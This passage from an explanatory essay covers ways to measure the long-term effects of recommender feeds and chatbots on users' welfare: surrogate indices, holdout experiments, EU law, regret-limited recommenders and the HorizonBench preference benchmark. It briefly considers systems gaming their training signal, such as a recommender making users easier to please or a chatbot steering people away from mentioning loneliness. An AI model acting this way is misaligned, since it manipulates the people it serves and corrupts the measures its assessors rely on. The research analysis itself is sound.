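Here the session rating is how people rated their sessions after one month, and planned evenings are evenings they spent on something they had meant to do. The team then tests a new feed for one month.

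| | Session rating | Planned evenings | Predicted June satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current feed | 6 | 2 | 5.8 |
| New feed | 7 | 1.5 | 6.1 |

The predicted effect is 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × (−0.5), or a gain of 0.3. The method requires a sound one-month comparison, which random assignment ensures. It also requires the short-term measures to capture the whole effect, so that two people with the same rating and the same number of planned evenings have the same expected outcome in June whichever feed they use. Finally, the relationship between the February measures and the June outcome must be the same in the trial as in the earlier data.

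Suppose the new feed ends each session with an especially pleasing clip. People rate their sessions more highly, but the rating is now a weaker guide to satisfaction in June, so each point is worth 0.4 instead of 0.5. Actual satisfaction with the new feed is then 2 + 0.4 × 7 + 0.4 × 1.5, or 5.4. The feed has lowered satisfaction by 0.4, although the index predicted a gain of 0.3.

The February data would not reveal this. Athey and colleagues show that when one dataset lacks the long-term outcome and the other lacks the treatment, the assumptions have no testable implications. In their similar example, clicks predict purchases when advertisements are informative, but clickbait advertisements get clicks without creating interest in the product. Also measuring time spent on the seller's website would reduce the error, because a misleading title cannot increase that time as easily.

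The method can work very well when the link between early and late outcomes is stable. Athey and colleagues tested it on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s, which had raised average employment at its Riverside site by 6.4 percentage points over nine years. They used data from three other sites to estimate the link. An index based on the first year and a half then predicted a gain of 6.1 points, while assuming that the early gain would last gave 11.7. But with only the first three months of data, the index predicted 1.1.

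Platforms have also had some success in predicting later results from early data. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, compared predictions from 14 days of Netflix data with results after 63 days. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, but always predicting "no clear effect" would have matched about 79% of the 63-day results, because those were not significant. The index found 65% of the changes that were clearly positive after 63 days, and none that it recommended proved clearly negative. However, the 63-day average included the first 14 days, and the outcome was one of the company's own metrics, so the result provides little evidence about users' welfare after half a year.

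The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop largely agreed that effects seldom change sign over time. Changes to the quality of content are one of the exceptions, and they are the kind that matters most for Ruth's feed:

- YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.
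- Facebook showed some users only relevant notifications. They spent less time on the site at first and more after a year.
- Facebook also weakened the rules that kept clickbait and similar material out of some users' feeds. These users were more active than others after a month and less active after two years.

Even these late results measure activity, so a feed that had built a strong habit would look good in them.

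A measure can also lose its meaning when a company starts to target it. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform that finds that people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and so sends a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but because of the notification rather than whatever used to link it to activity on day 60. For the same reason, the team's session ratings are most trustworthy while nobody trains the feed on them. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing substitutes for a well-run long-term experiment, even if a platform can run only a few to check its predictions.

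### Holdout groups and legal duties

The Knight-Georgetown Institute proposes requiring platforms to run long experiments. Each year a platform would freeze the design for a random group of users, called a holdout, for at least 12 months while everyone else received the updates. The holdout group would still receive changes meant only to prevent direct harm. The platform would compare the groups on retention, surveys of users' experience, and measures of harm and benefit such as well-being. It would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. The platform would not have to disclose its individual changes.

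This would address the main weakness of short tests, since a company would see when a change with early benefits had bad effects later. The audit is essential because a company could neglect the frozen version. If it stopped retraining the models that estimate relevance, the holdout group's feed would get worse, and the updates would look like an improvement. The institute also lets each platform define its own measures of harm, so a platform could pass the audit with measures that miss real harms.

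A holdout also can't show whether people would be better off without the feed, because it only compares this year's feed with last year's. If the feed was already bad for people like Ruth in January and the year's changes made no difference, the report would look reassuring even though both groups were badly off. The group that receives updates gets many of them, so a difference in December wouldn't show which update caused it. The changes also affect the holdout group, since both groups read posts written for the new ranking. Regulators would therefore also need an occasional comparison with no app or a very different feed.

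European law already requires some relevant evidence. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU must assess and reduce systemic risks, including serious negative effects on people's physical and mental well-being. They must also undergo independent audits and offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. Article 40 gives approved researchers access to data for studying these risks, and the detailed procedure for requesting non-public data has applied since October 2025. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned certain AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to. Since August 2025, it has also required the makers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to assess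 and reduce that risk. Neither law requires companies to show that their users are better off, and a feed that slowly changed Ruth's taste without deceiving her would probably fall outside the ban.

### Recommenders built on endorsement or regret

Forethought sketches a recommender that uses people's delayed judgements to build a feed they would still be glad, weeks later, to have viewed. The system would learn from ratings given after a few days, from which items led people on to things they found worthwhile or empty, and from the times when they would rather have done chores or taken a walk. Occasional interviews would help it interpret this sparse information. Users could also ask for something specific, such as a feed that is light but not mindless.

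Because the sources differ, an error in one might show up as a conflict with another. Forethought acknowledges that people may struggle to judge what was useful to them, and that a good system may need data only a good system could collect. A more serious problem is that training on later endorsement resembles the final-reward rule, so the system could succeed by making Ruth easier to please. Checking for this would require judgements the system had not trained on, including those she recorded in January.

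Griffith objects that the main obstacle is economic. The job site's simple method, which suggested jobs viewed by people with similar interests, worked because employers paid for good matches and applicants wanted them too. Even there, the free recommendation page drew so many people away from the paid search page that it cost the company thousands of dollars a day. On a feed funded by advertising, a version that left people happier but cut their time by 30% would also cut revenue, and managers would soon adjust it. The job site account is one engineer's recollection and the 30% figure is hypothetical, but they explain why a good measure may not be enough unless someone with the power to act on it wants the result.

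Another proposal is to recommend nothing when a suggestion would probably leave the user worse off. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, develop this idea for outings, where people pay for the journey even if they are disappointed. One of their rules permits a suggestion only if its net utility, after the cost of the journey, is likely enough not to be negative. The other limits expected regret:

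regret = net utility of the best available option − net utility of the suggestion

Suppose Ruth is free on Saturday. A furniture fair across town has a benefit of 8 and a travel cost of 5, so its net utility is 3. An open day at a nearby workshop has a benefit of 6 and a travel cost of 1, so its net utility is 5. Suggesting the fair instead of the open day would give a regret of 2. If the system's regret limit is 1, it may suggest the open day but not the fair.

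Uğurel and Yabe say the comparison is with what the user would have chosen independently, but their formula uses the best option available. The difference matters for people who are easily tempted. Suppose the workshop is closed, and Ruth's best option is to work on the chair at home, which is worth 5. The system counts that option but can suggest only outings. Left alone, Ruth would play a phone game worth 1, so the fair would leave her 2 points better off. But measured against the chair, the fair still has a regret of 2, so the system would suggest nothing and she would play the game.

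Uğurel and Yabe tested their rules on simulated travellers because nobody can observe what a traveller would have done without the suggestion. They also cite ethical and commercial objections to withholding recommendations at random on a large scale. But platforms already do this in holdout groups, and withholding an uncertain suggestion about a Saturday outing seems fairly harmless. A field trial could estimate the average benefit of withholding such suggestions, though not Ruth's own regret.

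### Following people who use chatbots

For chatbots, the period over which a user raises a topic matters as much as what the user says. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation with one who mentions them in a conversation once a week for ten weeks. The amount of text may be the same, but the second pattern may point to a greater risk. A safety test of single conversations would miss that pattern.

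Mitchell and colleagues compare three ways of gathering evidence over time. Trials can establish causes, but participants drop out and may behave differently if they know researchers are reading their conversations. Records of ordinary use avoid the artificial setting, but companies hold most of them, and outside events can explain the patterns in them. Researchers can put simulated users through conversations that would be unethical with real people, but simulated users drift into unrealistic behaviour over long periods and cannot reveal a harm that was absent from their training data. Combining the methods makes sense, as long as simulations only suggest what to look for, because simulated users have no lives that could get better or worse.

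The paper also discusses estimating people's mental state from their messages instead of from questionnaires. This would reduce the burden on participants and catch changes between surveys, but someone who never mentions loneliness may still be lonely. The paper goes further and recommends using such measures to train chatbots. If lonely-sounding messages lowered a model's reward, the model could learn to help people feel less lonely, or it could learn to steer them away from the subject. Training on the measure would therefore make it less reliable for judging the result, and the assessor would need another measure that was not used in training. Because people's goals change over the months, Mitchell and colleagues also favour asking for consent repeatedly, which would let participants object to uses of their data that they had not foreseen.

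A chatbot that serves someone for half a year also needs to notice when that person's preferences change. *HorizonBench*, for which Li and colleagues collected the ratings described earlier, tests this with 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users. In one example, a woman who enjoyed Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct advice. She mentions the job but never states the new preference. The model reads about six months of her conversations and must pick the best of five replies, one of which suits her old preference.

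The best of the 25 models tested, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time, and ten did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. All of them chose the outdated reply more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised the accuracy of two of the newest models by 11 to 22 percentage points. This suggests the models had more trouble working out what the new job implied than finding the relevant conversation. Li and colleagues deliberately made the questions hard by keeping only those that five models got wrong without seeing the history. They also count one new preference as correct, although a real chief executive might still enjoy a Socratic discussion.

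A perfect score would show that a model knows what a person wants now, but not that it leaves that person better off. Alice's assistant could recognise at once that she had come to prefer fast food and order it promptly, even if the assistant had caused the change. The benchmark cannot detect a chatbot's influence because its life events come from outside the conversations. The human ratings may be its most useful part for an assessor, since they give a rough idea of how much people's preferences change after events in their own lives.
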